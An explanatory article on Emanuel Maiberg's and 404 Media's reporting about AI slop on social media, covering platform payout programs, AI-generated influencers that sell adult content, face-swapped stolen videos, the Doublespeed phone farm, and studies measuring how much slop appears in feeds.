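# Emanuel Maiberg's reporting on AI slop on social media

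## Maiberg, 404 Media and the subject of the reporting

Emanuel Maiberg is a technology journalist and co-founder of 404 Media, a news site owned by its four founding journalists. He is one of the reporters who have most closely followed AI slop, which is low-effort text, images, audio or video that people generate with AI and publish in bulk for attention or money. He and his colleagues, especially Jason Koebler, have described who makes this material for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, how its makers earn money from it, and how the platforms respond when reporters contact them.

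### From Motherboard to 404 Media

Maiberg spent most of his earlier career as an editor. After freelancing for outlets including The Atlantic, Mashable and the games site IGN, he joined Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, as weekend editor in May 2016. He later served as its news editor, managing editor and executive editor (Ahmed, 2023, *Motherboard exec editor Maiberg to depart*). Vice went bankrupt and was sold in 2023. Maiberg and Koebler, Motherboard's editor-in-chief, left at the start of August. Three weeks later they launched 404 Media with two Motherboard colleagues, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox, according to The Daily Beast's *Ex-Vice Staffers Launch New Tech Outlet 404 Media Weeks After Bankruptcy Sale*.

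In its launch statement, 404 Media promised "ground-up reporting". The founders meant that they would embed themselves in online communities and treat drivers, repairers and sex workers as better informed about a technology than the executives who sell it. They planned to fund the work through subscriptions and advertising. Talking Biz News' *Four staffers leave Motherboard to start 404 Media* repeats Maiberg's remark to The New York Times that the site was "by humans for humans".

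404 Media's founders sell journalism written by humans. According to a notice at the top of *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, human journalists write the site for "real people, not AI scrapers, bots, or a search algorithm". The site competes with AI slop for readers' attention, and its reporters write about slop with open dislike, so it seems reasonable to discount their adjectives somewhat. There is less reason to discount the account names, prices and follower counts in the articles, since anyone could look them up at the time.

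Much of Maiberg's work on AI concerns sexual images of real people. Stanley, in *Should creators be concerned about Instagram's AI developments?*, credits him with an April 2024 investigation of Instagram advertisements for apps that turn photographs of women into fake nudes. His 404 Media author page, *Emanuel Maiberg*, lists a 2025 article reporting that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was hosting 5,000 models for making sexual content of real people without their consent. He also covers video games and AI in the workplace. Beyond social media, his slop reporting covers AI-generated ebooks in public libraries, Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated content and the volunteers who track AI music on Spotify.

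### What counts as AI slop

"Slop" is a term of contempt, so it is hard to define neutrally. Wikipedia's *AI slop* defines it as content that people perceive as lacking effort, quality or meaning, and that its makers mass-produce as clickbait to gain attention or income. Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society both chose "slop" as their 2025 word of the year.

Perceived quality is the weakest part of the definition because it depends on who is looking. The art curator Francesco D'Isa, cited in a later version of *AI slop*, thinks that most of what humans make has "always been slop" too. Volume and motive are easier to establish, and the 404 Media articles mostly use these. In a passage quoted in *You Are Just a Guest on Meta's A.I.-Filled Platforms*, on the blog Pixel Envy, Koebler calls slop a "brute force attack" on the algorithms that control the internet and argues that its makers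 target those algorithms rather than people. Such a maker can work without knowing what viewers like. He automates his posting, sometimes to hundreds of posts a day according to Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era*, and waits for a few posts to spread.

Slop is produced in volume and need not resemble anyone. One example from Facebook is an AI-generated picture of a house shaped like a mushroom. A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that imitates a named person's face, body or voice, and it can be a single, carefully made forgery. The categories overlap when someone copies famous people in bulk, and Maiberg has covered two examples for 404 Media. *AI Slop of Musk and Trump on TikTok Racks Up 700 Million Views* describes TikTok accounts that publish motivational talks in AI versions of Donald Trump's and Elon Musk's voices. *Instagram AI Influencers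 Are Defaming Celebrities With Sex Scandals* describes Instagram accounts that show invented women in bed with athletes and actors.

Those invented women are AI-generated influencers, which are social media accounts that somebody runs as a made-up person with an AI-made face or body. They also include a less obvious borderline case. In April 2024, 404 Media's *'AI Instagram Influencers' Are Deepfaking Their Faces Onto Real Women's Bodies* described makers who took videos from real models and sex workers and replaced the face with an artificial one. This is the same technique used in deepfakes, but no viewer would recognize the face because it belongs to nobody. It wrongs the woman in the original video, whose body and work are used without her name.

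Ordinary spam is older and broader than either. It covers any unwanted material that people send or post in bulk, with or without generative AI. Some of the TikTok accounts in 404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers and the AI Tools That Enable Them* ran stolen celebrity clips beside footage of the video game Minecraft, so the pictures were not AI-generated. Spam also often has a further aim, such as drawing the reader to an outside site or a fraudulent offer, whereas slop can earn money just from being watched. In practice the same operators do both. LAist reported that researchers at Georgetown and Stanford examined more than 100 Facebook pages that regularly posted AI content and found many of them engaged in spam and scams.

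### Engagement, algorithms and the price of a view

Engagement, an advertising term that recurs throughout the reporting, means what users do with a post, such as liking it, commenting on it, sharing it or spending time watching it. Both horrified and admiring comments count. A recommendation algorithm is the software that chooses which posts each user sees, and platforms use engagement to decide what to show next. If early viewers linger on a post, the software shows it to more people and shows the early viewers more posts like it. The reader who alerted 404 Media to the face-swapped Instagram accounts had noticed this in his own feed. He wrote that once he had looked at a few of them, "it starts to serve you more and more".

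People make money from views partly through creator payout programs, in which a platform pays those who post according to views or other engagement. Examples include Facebook's performance bonus and TikTok's Creativity Program Beta. The value of a view depends on CPM, the advertising price of a thousand views, which varies by the viewer's country. As a hypothetical example, if advertisers pay $10 per thousand views in the United States and $1 in India, a video brings in $1,000 of advertising from 100,000 American views but $100 from 100,000 Indian views, before the platform takes its share. The maker's location does not affect these amounts. A slop farm, a person or business that runs accounts or pages to publish AI slop for income, can therefore operate from a country with low wages and target viewers in a country with high advertising prices.

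Payouts from platforms are only one source of income. People who run AI-generated influencers mostly use Instagram to attract customers for nude images they sell on other sites. Others charge companies to promote products through artificial accounts.

### Who reported what

The bylines show a fairly clear division of the coverage, with Facebook mainly Jason Koebler's subject, although readers often credit the work to 404 Media as a whole or to whichever reporter they heard discussing it. Koebler's author page, 404 Media's *Jason Koebler*, includes a December 2023 article on stolen, AI-generated images that Facebook users took for real photographs. He followed it with 404 Media's *Facebook's AI Spam Isn't the 'Dead Internet'*, on the mixture of people, bots and taken-over accounts that respond to such images. In August 2024 he published the investigation of Facebook's bonus payments, which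 the programmer and blogger Willison credits to him by name. Late that year he wrote 404 Media's *Absurd AI Slop About How Elon Musk Will Fix America Is Megaviral on Facebook*.

The two men reported on Instagram together. In November 2024 they published 404 Media's *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry*, with support from the magazine WIRED. People who use AI-generated influencers to sell adult content, often with video stolen from real women, call the practice "AI pimping". Maiberg later described the year's work on these accounts as something "Jason and I wrote", without distinguishing the April article from the November one.

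From 2025 Maiberg continued to cover the subject, largely under his own name. He wrote about the Trump and Musk voices, and then about a network of fake models given the appearance of Down syndrome with AI, in 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome Who Sell Nudes*. His first article on Doublespeed, *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of 'Synthetic Influencers' to Manipulate Social Media* (Maiberg, 2025), appeared in October. Doublespeed, a startup funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), operates many social media accounts through a phone farm, a large set of real, centrally controlled smartphones. Two more articles, 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* and 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*, covered intrusions into its systems. Early in 2026 he returned to Instagram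 with 404 Media's *Two Heads, Three Boobs*, on the "AI babe meta", the site's name for whichever gimmick currently wins attention for AI-generated influencers.

Both of the later hacking articles appear on Maiberg's author page, but 404 Media lists joint articles there as well as solo ones. The listings therefore show that he contributed to both, but not whether he worked alone.

| Date | Author | Article | Platform |
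|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Koebler | *Facebook Is Being Overrun With Stolen, AI-Generated Images* | Facebook |
| April 2024 | 404 Media | *'AI Instagram Influencers'* | Instagram |
| By July 2024 | Koebler | *Facebook's AI Spam Isn't the 'Dead Internet'* | Facebook |
| August 2024 | Koebler | *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* | Facebook |
| November 2024 | Koebler and Maiberg | *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry* | Instagram |
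| Late 2024 | Koebler | *Absurd AI Slop About How Elon Musk Will Fix America* | Facebook |
| February 2025 | Maiberg | *AI Slop of Musk and Trump on TikTok* | TikTok |
| 2025 | Maiberg | *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* | Instagram |
| October 2025 | Maiberg | *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of 'Synthetic Influencers'* | Several |
| December 2025 | Maiberg | *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm* | TikTok |
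| January 2026 | Maiberg | *Instagram AI Influencers Are Defaming Celebrities* | Instagram |
| Early 2026 | Maiberg | *Two Heads, Three Boobs* | Instagram |
| Spring 2026 | Maiberg | *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* | TikTok |

### How the reporters work

Some of these stories began with tips from readers, and Maiberg's articles include his email address and a request for more. The reporters start with a handful of accounts and look for related ones. Instagram lets users browse all the short videos that share an audio clip. Maiberg reported in 404 Media in January 2026 that clicking the audio in a video about a fake celebrity scandal led him to dozens of similar videos. He connected the accounts in the Down syndrome network because they reused the same biographies and videos and, in some cases, linked to the same payment pages.

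One Instagram account that posed as conjoined twins made money by sending its followers to a paid channel on the messaging service Telegram. The channel had 225 subscribers, and the smallest package of Telegram's currency that would cover the entry fee cost $11.79. Maiberg multiplied the two figures to estimate that the channel had taken in at least $2,652.75. The estimate assumes that every subscriber paid to enter, and it does not subtract any share that Telegram kept.

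Much of the rest comes from the makers themselves, because many of them teach their methods. For the April 2024 article, 404 Media found a YouTube tutorial with 340,000 views that showed viewers how to download a stranger's videos and swap the face. For the November investigation, the reporters read several such guides and the makers' Discord channels. According to Gizmodo, Koebler also bought instructions and tools and set up his own slop operation. Such instructions are good evidence of technique, because a reporter can test them, but poor evidence of income, because people who sell courses on getting rich have a strong incentive to exaggerate. The influencers' promises of $10,000 a month in 404 Media's article on TikTok spammers are therefore only sales claims unless payment records support them.

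The reporters have relied on outsiders for larger counts. Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs a trust and safety program at Cornell Tech and used to work at Google, compiled a list of around 900 of the accounts in the November 2024 investigation. Maiberg's article on the TikTok voices also took its count from Mantzarlis (2025), in *Musk & Trump AI motivational slopaganda got 700 million TikTok views*. In the Doublespeed case, an anonymous hacker provided information from inside the company that the reporters could not have found by browsing TikTok.

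The reporters then ask the companies for comment but get little in reply. In April 2024 Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, deleted the accounts the reporter had sent and replied only with a link to a blog post about labeling AI content. Fanvue, a subscription site for adult content, removed one account and said it had broken the rules. Patreon did not answer. A deletion after a reporter's email is modest confirmation that the account broke some rule, but it also removes the evidence from public view.

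Reporting of this kind can establish that a practice exists, how people carry it out and where their income comes from, but not how common it is. Reporters search for accounts that fit a pattern, so they get a count without a total to compare it with, and 900 accounts might be a large or a trivial share of the influencers on Instagram. The count can be too low. Mantzarlis told 404 Media that he could easily have found 900 more, and that he stopped only because Instagram restricted the account he was using to collect them. Koebler likewise said in Marketplace's *"AI pimping" accounts are exploding on social media* (2024) that there were too many to track. Reporters can also overestimate how common the practice is, because spending weeks looking at AI-generated influencers trains the recommendation algorithm to show them far more than other people see. A fair estimate would need a random sample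 of posts, or better still of views, drawn from the platforms' records.

It is also hard for an outsider to tell who is viewing these images. According to Willison (2024), Koebler spent several months messaging 300 people who had commented on bizarre AI-generated images on Facebook to learn what they thought of them, but had no success. The number of comments under such an image therefore does not show how many came from people who believed it was real, people who did not care, or automated accounts.

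## How platforms pay for slop

Creator payout programs pay for attention whether or not viewers believe a picture, so people who live on these programs don't need to know if viewers were fooled. They learn a format from a tutorial, generate images or videos in that format, and post them many times a day, often through several accounts. Most of the posts reach few people. When the recommendation algorithm spreads one, they make more like it. If the account is in the platform's payout program, the platform pays them according to how the post performed.

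### The Facebook bonus in 2024

Jason Koebler documented the use of this method on Facebook in an August 2024 article for 404 Media. He described a YouTube tutorial in Hindi by Gyan Abhishek, whose channel had 136,000 subscribers. In it, Abhishek shows his audience Facebook pages they could imitate. One page, "Anita Kumari", had 112,000 followers and posted almost nothing but AI-generated pictures of starving children, natural disasters and emaciated people. Abhishek points to a picture of a skeletal old man covered in insects and says that Indian viewers are emotional and will like, comment on and share it. He advises his audience to make money from similar pictures through Facebook's Performance bonus. He demonstrates making the pictures with Ideogram, an image generator with a free plan.

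Abhishek says that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes, and that a picture with 700 likes must have earned $100. At his own rate, it would have earned $70. The error is small, but it shows that he was guessing a stranger's income from the likes on the screen, and he had a channel to promote.

Abhishek explains the income of another page, "Dream Home", differently. The page had 113,000 followers and showed houses shaped like roosters, giraffes and hummingbirds. He says its traffic comes mainly from the United States, where CPM is high, so fewer views bring in more money. This is hard to reconcile with a flat price per like, which would not depend on where viewers lived. The price per like he quoted may have been a rough average.

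His point about American viewers is sound, though, and it helps explain why makers in India, Vietnam and the Philippines aim at them. Koebler wrote in 404 Media that payouts that seem marginal by American standards go further in countries such as India and Vietnam. Language is not much of an obstacle, because a picture of a strange house needs no translation and, according to Gizmodo, makers can find simple English prompts for the image generators in Telegram channels.

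The investigation's best evidence of income is a podcast in which one slop maker showed his account's earnings page. According to Gizmodo, the page listed $431 for a picture of a train made of leaves, and the interviewer remarked that people "don't even make this much money in a month". An earnings page is better evidence than an estimate based on likes, but the maker chose what to show, and other posts earned only a few cents.

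For his own slop operation, Koebler bought FewFeed, a program that automates posting to Facebook, and ran a page using prompts from the tutorials. He wrote that the methods work, because he had used them to flood Facebook with slop, but Willison's summary of the 404 Media article calls the page unsuccessful. Both can be true, since posting in bulk does not guarantee an audience. People who sell guides and software on sites such as Fiverr and Gumroad have a safer income, because buyers pay them whether or not the buyers' pages earn anything.

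### What Facebook and YouTube pay for now

Meta has since merged the Performance bonus into a wider program, Facebook Content Monetization, which it introduced in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that the program would replace the bonus and two advertising schemes over the following year. It pays for short videos (reels), stories, photos and text posts.

Facebook now bases payment on "qualified views", which exclude repeat views by the same person in one session, views shorter than five seconds and views of posts that break its policies, according to Meta's *New tips to help you earn on Facebook Content Monetization* (2026). Meta shows each creator an approximate rate per thousand qualified views. At a hypothetical rate of 50 cents, a reel with 400,000 qualified views out of a million would earn about $200. Longer watch time can raise the payout. Likes and comments help mainly by spreading the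 post further, so Abhishek's price per like would be a poor guide today. Meta does confirm the other half of his advice, that payouts vary with the region where people view the post.

An outsider cannot calculate what a given page earns because Meta does not publish how it weighs these signals, as Cinque (2026) points out in *Why Meta is paying for controversial content*. Meta also admits creators by invitation, without public criteria. Its *Creator Fast Track* (2026) put total payments to Facebook creators at nearly $3 billion for 2025, 35% more than the year before. Reels received 60% of the money, leaving roughly $1.2 billion for stories, photos and text. These formats include the still pictures that the 2024 tutorials taught people to make, but Meta gave no separate figure for AI-generated posts.

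AI-generated posts seem to qualify as original content. The guidelines in Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) define original content as material that the account's owner filmed or produced directly. They penalize people who copy others' posts with minor edits, and they do not mention AI. Someone who generates his own mushroom house could meet the definition, while someone who habitually reposts other people's could lose his payouts.

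On December 2, 2026, Meta announced that it would limit the reach of realistic AI-generated posts whose makers have not labeled them. Labeled posts are still allowed, and Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Instagram exempts obviously unreal material, such as animated dramas about fruit. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* that people who repeatedly fail to label their posts face restrictions on their whole profile or page. The rule affects income indirectly, because a post that Facebook stops recommending gets fewer qualified views.

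Reports from 2026 suggest that people still earn money by posting AI slop, although none provides full financial accounts. *Content Creator's AI-Generated Facebook Posts Rake In $10K-Plus A Month* (Michelle, 2026) describes a man in Mississippi who says he earns that much from fictional posts that provoke outrage, which he creates with help from AI. If he is right about his income, slop can also pay well by American standards. Such an income is probably unusual, since Meta treats earning $10,000 a year as worth celebrating.

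In the Philippines, a Facebook page called PH News Now showed an AI-generated newsreader who promised parents a school grant that did not exist. Docot (2026), in *Truth, a casualty in Meta’s content monetization program*, counted more than 1.5 million views for six clips the page had posted twice each. The newsreader also told parents to register through an online form, so payouts may not have been the page's only purpose. Docot found at least five other pages that had active monetization status even though fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged them for disinformation. A page with that status can earn money, but the status doesn't show how much it has earned or how much of its material is AI-generated.

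YouTube's payment terms cover AI more explicitly. The company refuses to pay for AI-generated videos made from generic templates that give "the impression of mass production", but it will pay someone who uses AI to visualize their own character and story. It also refuses to pay channels on which an AI persona poses as an expert on health, law, finance or politics. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* that the company stopped paying for AI-generated music in December 2026.

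Reviewers have to use judgment to apply the template rule, and YouTube says they cannot check every video. They may look at a channel's main theme, its newest videos and its most viewed ones. The narrated histories described in 404 Media's *AI-Generated Boring History Videos Are Flooding YouTube and Drowning Out Real History* would be hard for them to judge. Most of these videos run for more than three hours, on subjects such as medieval cures, and people play them to fall asleep. Each has a different topic, so a channel full of them can look educational to a reviewer who samples a few minutes.

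### Trump and Musk on TikTok

Maiberg's TikTok reporting gives audience figures but no payment figures. In February 2025 he wrote in 404 Media about the motivational talks in AI versions of Trump's and Musk's voices. Mantzarlis had counted about 400 such videos from some two dozen accounts, with more than 700 million views in total. That averages about 1.75 million views per video, although a few popular ones may account for much of the total. The largest account, Zack D Film, had 838,800 followers.

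These numbers are not enough to calculate what the makers earned, because they leave out which accounts belonged to TikTok's payout program, which views counted toward payment and where the viewers lived. If every view had qualified, the videos would have brought in $70,000 at a hypothetical 10 cents per thousand views, or $700,000 at $1 per thousand. If none of the accounts was in the program, TikTok paid nothing, and any income came from advertisers or from sales elsewhere.

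### Slop as a brute force attack

With his "brute force" argument, Koebler tries to explain why such odd material does so well. In 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms*, from March 2025, he compares slop makers to a hacker who does not know a four-digit PIN and tries 0000, then 0001, and so on. Almost every guess fails, but each guess takes almost no effort and one of them must be right. His example of a successful guess is a short reel, with 362 million views, in which a creature in a shopping mall turns into a spider and then into a nightmarish giraffe.

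Suppose someone posts 500 pictures, and one earns $100 while the rest earn nothing. The average is 20 cents a picture, which is a reasonable return if each takes a few seconds to generate, but far too little for an illustrator who spends an afternoon on each. Generative AI makes the business possible because failed pictures take so little work, even if it doesn't make any single post more likely to succeed.

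The comparison fits the target less well. A PIN screen gives no hint that a guess was close, whereas a platform shows makers how many people watched each post. Makers can also see which of their competitors' posts did well, and use both to improve their guesses. Koebler's view that they target algorithms rather than people also seems overstated. Recommendation algorithms respond largely to what people watch and react to, so someone who tests an algorithm is also indirectly testing people. Fake engagement weakens that link but probably does not break it.

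### Foreign-run political accounts

Koebler extended the argument to politics in November 2025, after a new feature on X revealed where accounts are based. "MAGA Nadine" was in Morocco, "Ivanka News" in Nigeria and "Barron Trump News" in Macedonia. In 404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle*, he argues that payout programs are almost entirely to blame for such accounts. He writes that every large platform pays people whose posts go viral, and that free AI tools let people abroad mass-produce divisive American content. The higher pay for American views, which led people to aim the mushroom houses at Americans, would lead them to aim political posts at Americans too.

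The locations fit this explanation, but would also fit a government propaganda operation or a foreigner who sincerely supports Trump. Records of which accounts X paid would be a better test. Other reporting supports a commercial motive in some cases. Sherwood News' *Meta, like Twitter, is also paying people to generate AI slop* describes people in Vietnam who programmed large numbers of AI bots to earn money from X's revenue-sharing scheme. Cinque describes "meme factories" in Indonesia, India and China that post in groups supporting One Nation, an Australian party, without really knowing who its leader is.

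Slop channels also cover war news. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) identifies a group of channels where synthetic voices narrate most of the videos. Five of the channels show an AI-generated newsreader behind a digital desk. On at least one channel, the operator left a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in the published video descriptions. A propagandist would presumably have been more careful, so the operator seems to have been aiming for volume. Together, the evidence makes payouts a plausible major cause of foreign-run political accounts, but it does not show that payouts explain them "almost entirely."

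### Counts of how common slop is

Reporters chose all of these cases because they were striking. AI Forensics, a Paris-based non-profit, took a more systematic approach in June 2025. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling et al., 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, such as #trump, #health and #history, in Spain, Germany and Poland. On TikTok, about 25% of the results contained AI-generated imagery. Accounts that specialize in automated production had posted more than 80% of that material, which supports the part of Koebler's argument about volume.

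The researchers counted any post made wholly or partly with AI-generated images or video, whether or not it was low-effort, which inflates their figure as a measure of slop. But they largely left out AI-generated voices, which lowers the figure because they would have missed many videos like those of Trump and Musk. They used search results because a personal feed changes with what its owner watches, but the two can differ greatly. On Instagram they found only 13 AI-generated posts among the top results, at a time when Koebler's own Instagram feed was full of them.

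AI Forensics then studied the producers in *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, which covers 354 automated TikTok accounts with more than 43,000 posts and 4.5 billion views. According to the Guardian's report on the study, *Anti-immigrant material among AI-generated content getting billions of views on TikTok*, the accounts collected those views within a month. The average is about 105,000 views per post, far below the 1.75 million for the Trump and Musk videos, and is probably closer to what a productive slop farm can expect. Because the researchers selected accounts that specialize in AI content, the study cannot show what share of TikTok such accounts make up.

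*AI-created videos are flooding YouTube, experts say* (Bharadia, 2025) reports that nine of the 100 fastest-growing YouTube channels in July 2025 showed only AI-generated content, according to a Guardian analysis of data from the analytics firm Playboard. Ranking channels by growth favors new ones, and the count excluded channels that mixed AI with other footage.

Kapwing, a video-editing company, surveyed established channels instead. It took the 100 most popular in each country, 15,000 in all, and found that 278 of them, just under 2%, contain only AI slop, according to the Guardian report that Grunberg quotes in *Channels*. A copy of the same report, Ammon News' *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*, gives the channels' combined revenue as an estimated $117 million a year, or about $420,000 each. The income is very uneven. The Decoder reports Kapwing's estimate for the top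 ten as $33.6 million, 29% of the total. These are outside estimates for channels that had already succeeded, so they are little help in judging the prospects of someone who has just watched a tutorial.

Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and classified the first 500 short videos it received. It counted 104 of them, or 21%, as slop. None of the first 16 were slop, but the proportion then rose. The 21% figure for videos is compatible with the 2% figure for channels, because slop channels can upload far more often and the feed draws on channels outside the top 100. Kapwing acknowledged that only Google could say whether the algorithm favored slop or people were just uploading a lot of it.

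The newest and highest figure comes from Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, which uses data from May 2026. Of the first 500 videos shown to a new TikTok account, 294 (59%) were slop. Kapwing describes slop as careless and low-quality, but it counted every video with obviously AI-generated visuals, which would include a carefully made AI animation. It also counted low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voices. Kapwing separately checked 10,742 videos under popular tags in 20 categories and found that slop made up 57.4% of children's videos, 35% of science and education videos, and 1.3% of fashion videos.

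Kapwing concludes that TikTok gives a new user nearly three times as much slop as YouTube does. The evidence for that ratio is weak, because Kapwing used only one account on each platform and ran the YouTube test in 2025, when there may have been less slop everywhere. The study's tag survey is stronger. It suggests that how much slop viewers see depends heavily on the subject, and that a small child watching TikTok will see a very different amount from someone who follows fashion.

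## Fake influencers that sell adult content and products

Many slop makers use a platform such as Instagram or TikTok only to find customers. The platform shows their posts for free, and the makers earn money from viewers who pay for adult content on another site, or from companies with something to sell. A maker who sells something can earn a living from a few buyers, and a platform can't cut off that income by refusing to pay for views.

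### From Instagram to a paid page

The person behind an AI-generated influencer posts free pictures and short videos on Instagram, with a profile link that leads, sometimes through another page of links, to a place where followers can pay. This may be Fanvue, an OnlyFans competitor that allows AI-generated models; Patreon, where fans pay a monthly fee; or a private Telegram channel. In April 2024, 404 Media described an AI-generated woman with 94,000 Instagram followers and a Fanvue page that cost $5 a month, and another with 258,000 followers whose creator charged $20 a month on Patreon.

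The face stays the same from video to video, but the body often changes because makers take footage from several women. Whoever ran the $5 account reposted an Australian model's video, with the artificial face over hers, two days after she published it. Guides recommend putting the face on real footage because it makes the influencer more believable. The women don't have to be well known. The narrator of one tutorial demonstrated the method on a stranger with just over 2,000 followers.

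Koebler told Marketplace that some guides call the trade the "loneliness business", because customers are buying the fantasy that the woman is real. It therefore matters more here that viewers believe she is real than it does for content made to earn payouts. The makers, many of them men, share scripts for talking to customers, and many have bots do the talking.

Some people who make AI-generated influencers start selling courses on how to do it. The person behind one called Emily Pellegrini turned her account into an advertisement for a course that cost about $250.

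### The November 2024 investigation

By November 2024, "AI pimping" had grown from the handful of accounts in the April article into a trade with its own tools, guides and chat groups. Koebler and Maiberg reviewed more than 1,000 AI-generated influencers on Instagram, about 900 of them from Mantzarlis's list. According to 404 Media, 100 of the accounts had posted at least some stolen video with a swapped face. The other 900 posted fully AI-generated images, although some makers had trained their image generators on real photographs. The two figures of 900 seem to match by coincidence.

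The article begins by describing "hundreds" of influencers who steal videos from real models, but the reporters counted only about 100, a tenth of the accounts they reviewed. The other accounts still compete with human performers for attention, though the reporters did not find them putting a new face on a particular woman's body.

Of the 100 accounts with stolen video, 60 identified themselves as AI-generated. Even an honest label is misleading here, because a viewer who reads "virtual model" will probably assume that the whole woman is artificial, when only her face is.

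Elaina St James, an adult content creator who promotes her work on Instagram, told 404 Media that she used to get between 1 million and 5 million views a month there. In the ten months before the article, she had never passed a million, and she sometimes got fewer than 500,000. She thought competition from AI-generated influencers was "probably one of the reasons", but cautioned that changes to Instagram's algorithm could also have contributed.

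That caution seems right. Koebler said in the Marketplace interview that Meta had banned many adult performers' accounts, and that Instagram's algorithm had recently been promoting its short videos. Either could affect a performer's reach without competition from AI. To separate the causes, someone would have to compare performers like St James with human creators in fields that AI-generated influencers had not entered. Her case is clearer evidence that performers may be reluctant to report fake accounts. She wanted to report them to Meta, but worried that doing so would draw scrutiny to her own account.

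### The AI babe meta

As more people created fake influencers, generic AI-generated women stopped standing out, and Maiberg's later articles cover what the makers tried next. In 404 Media's phrase "AI babe meta", "meta" is a video game term for the strategy that currently works best, not a reference to the company Meta.

The early niches were tame, such as redheads and older women. 404 Media reported that a network of invented women with Down syndrome appeared in 2025, and that its operators had altered videos of human creators. Other makers invented women with amputated limbs, dwarfism or vitiligo, which causes patches of skin to lose their color.

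By January 2026, fake celebrity scandals had become popular with fake influencer accounts. The pictures Maiberg found included LeBron James, Dwayne Johnson and Nicolás Maduro, and the accounts sent followers to a site that sold nude images, 404 Media reported. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, separately examined half a dozen accounts that posted fake pictures with celebrities. Together they had about a million followers, and all but one had a Fanvue profile. Most did not disclose on Instagram that they were AI-generated, and their makers seemed to have worded the Fanvue profiles to partly conceal it there too.

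Indicator's findings match Maiberg's on where the money comes from, but they suggest that sex is not always what attracts an audience and that a famous face may be enough. One invented woman's biggest success was a set of pictures with the wrestler and actor John Cena in a gym, which got more than 3.2 million likes.

The "conjoined twins", Valeria and Camelia, followed soon after. Their Instagram account gained more than 260,000 followers in six weeks, and two posts on X about its absurdity got over 11 million views. Whoever ran the account answered followers' questions with an elaborate backstory about a Florida childhood and the difficulty of dating.

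Maiberg's estimate of at least $2,652.75 for the twins' Telegram channel equals what its 225 subscribers would have spent if each had bought the smallest package of Telegram's currency, 750 stars for $11.79. Joining cost 692 stars, so the channel would have received about $2,450 at the same price per star, before any fees. But the estimate leaves out anything subscribers bought after joining.

The twins had one paying subscriber for roughly every 1,150 followers. If the $5 Fanvue account from 2024 had attracted subscribers at the same rate, it would have had about 80 among its 94,000 followers and made about $400 a month. That is far below the $10,000 a month that people selling advice to TikTok spammers promised, although a maker can run several accounts and charge extra for individual pictures.

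In 404 Media, Maiberg gives two explanations for the escalation. One is that people can now generate any image they can describe, so curiosity and sex drive will push pornography towards whatever nobody has seen before. The other is that unusual, shocking or inflammatory posts get more engagement on all social media, and makers of AI-generated influencers respond to that incentive like everyone else.

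If the first explanation is mainly right, the makers are serving people who want to buy these particular images, whereas the second implies that they are attracting onlookers, a few of whom will buy something. The twins fit the second better, since millions of people looked and 225 paid. But Maiberg notes that developers have built several AI models specifically to generate images of amputees, which suggests that some people do want those particular images. Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that vary by gimmick.

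*AI Comedians Are Stealing Jokes on Instagram to Sell OnlyFans Subscriptions* (Torpey, 2026) describes accounts whose operators, in the autumn of 2026, took working comics' routines, used AI to put a different body on the stage, and advertised a subscription page. One account, under the name Tiffany Sloane, dated from September 11 and had about 375,000 followers by October 5. The comedian George Brett Olson complained that it had taken his joke and his outfit and ruined the punchline. Another comic, Olivia Carter, could not at first see the copies of her routine because the account that posted them had blocked her.

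Justine Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, called the Sloane account "a genius OnlyFans marketing hack". She thought the page it advertised belonged to a real woman. If Moore is right, the same method now works as advertising for human performers, who would be competing with St James while using the tools she complained about.

### Doublespeed and its phone farm

Moore's firm had already invested in a company that supplies fake influencers to advertisers. Maiberg at first suspected Doublespeed was satire. He said on the 404 Media podcast that he spent quite a bit of time checking whether it was real, because its website so openly offered to fill social media with fake people. Koebler added that spammers who build such tools usually try to keep them quiet.

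Doublespeed's clients pay for a dashboard where they can generate posts and publish them through artificial accounts. In October 2025 Maiberg reported prices of $1,500 to $7,500 a month. The top plan allowed 3,000 posts, or $2.50 each. Clients pay whether or not their posts succeed. The company said a person did the last 5% of the work as "touch up" and AI did the rest. The accounts run on a phone farm because activity on real phones looks more like ordinary use. When a post does well, the system makes many variations of it, which automates much of what Koebler called a brute force attack.

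On its page *Doublespeed*, the investor a16z presents the service as a way to save labor. It says that one person can now do what used to take 30 creators and $40,000, at a tenth of the cost, and does not mention that platforms forbid fake accounts. Zuhair Lakhani, one of Doublespeed's two founders, claimed that a client got 4.7 million views in less than four weeks from 15 accounts. If that client was on the $7,500 plan, a thousand views cost about $1.60, which would probably be cheap advertising if the viewers were real people in rich countries.

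Maiberg doubted the website's promise of entirely AI-generated influencers because the profile he found used still photographs of real people whose faces were out of view. He assumed someone had taken the photographs from other accounts. Some of the posts were identical.

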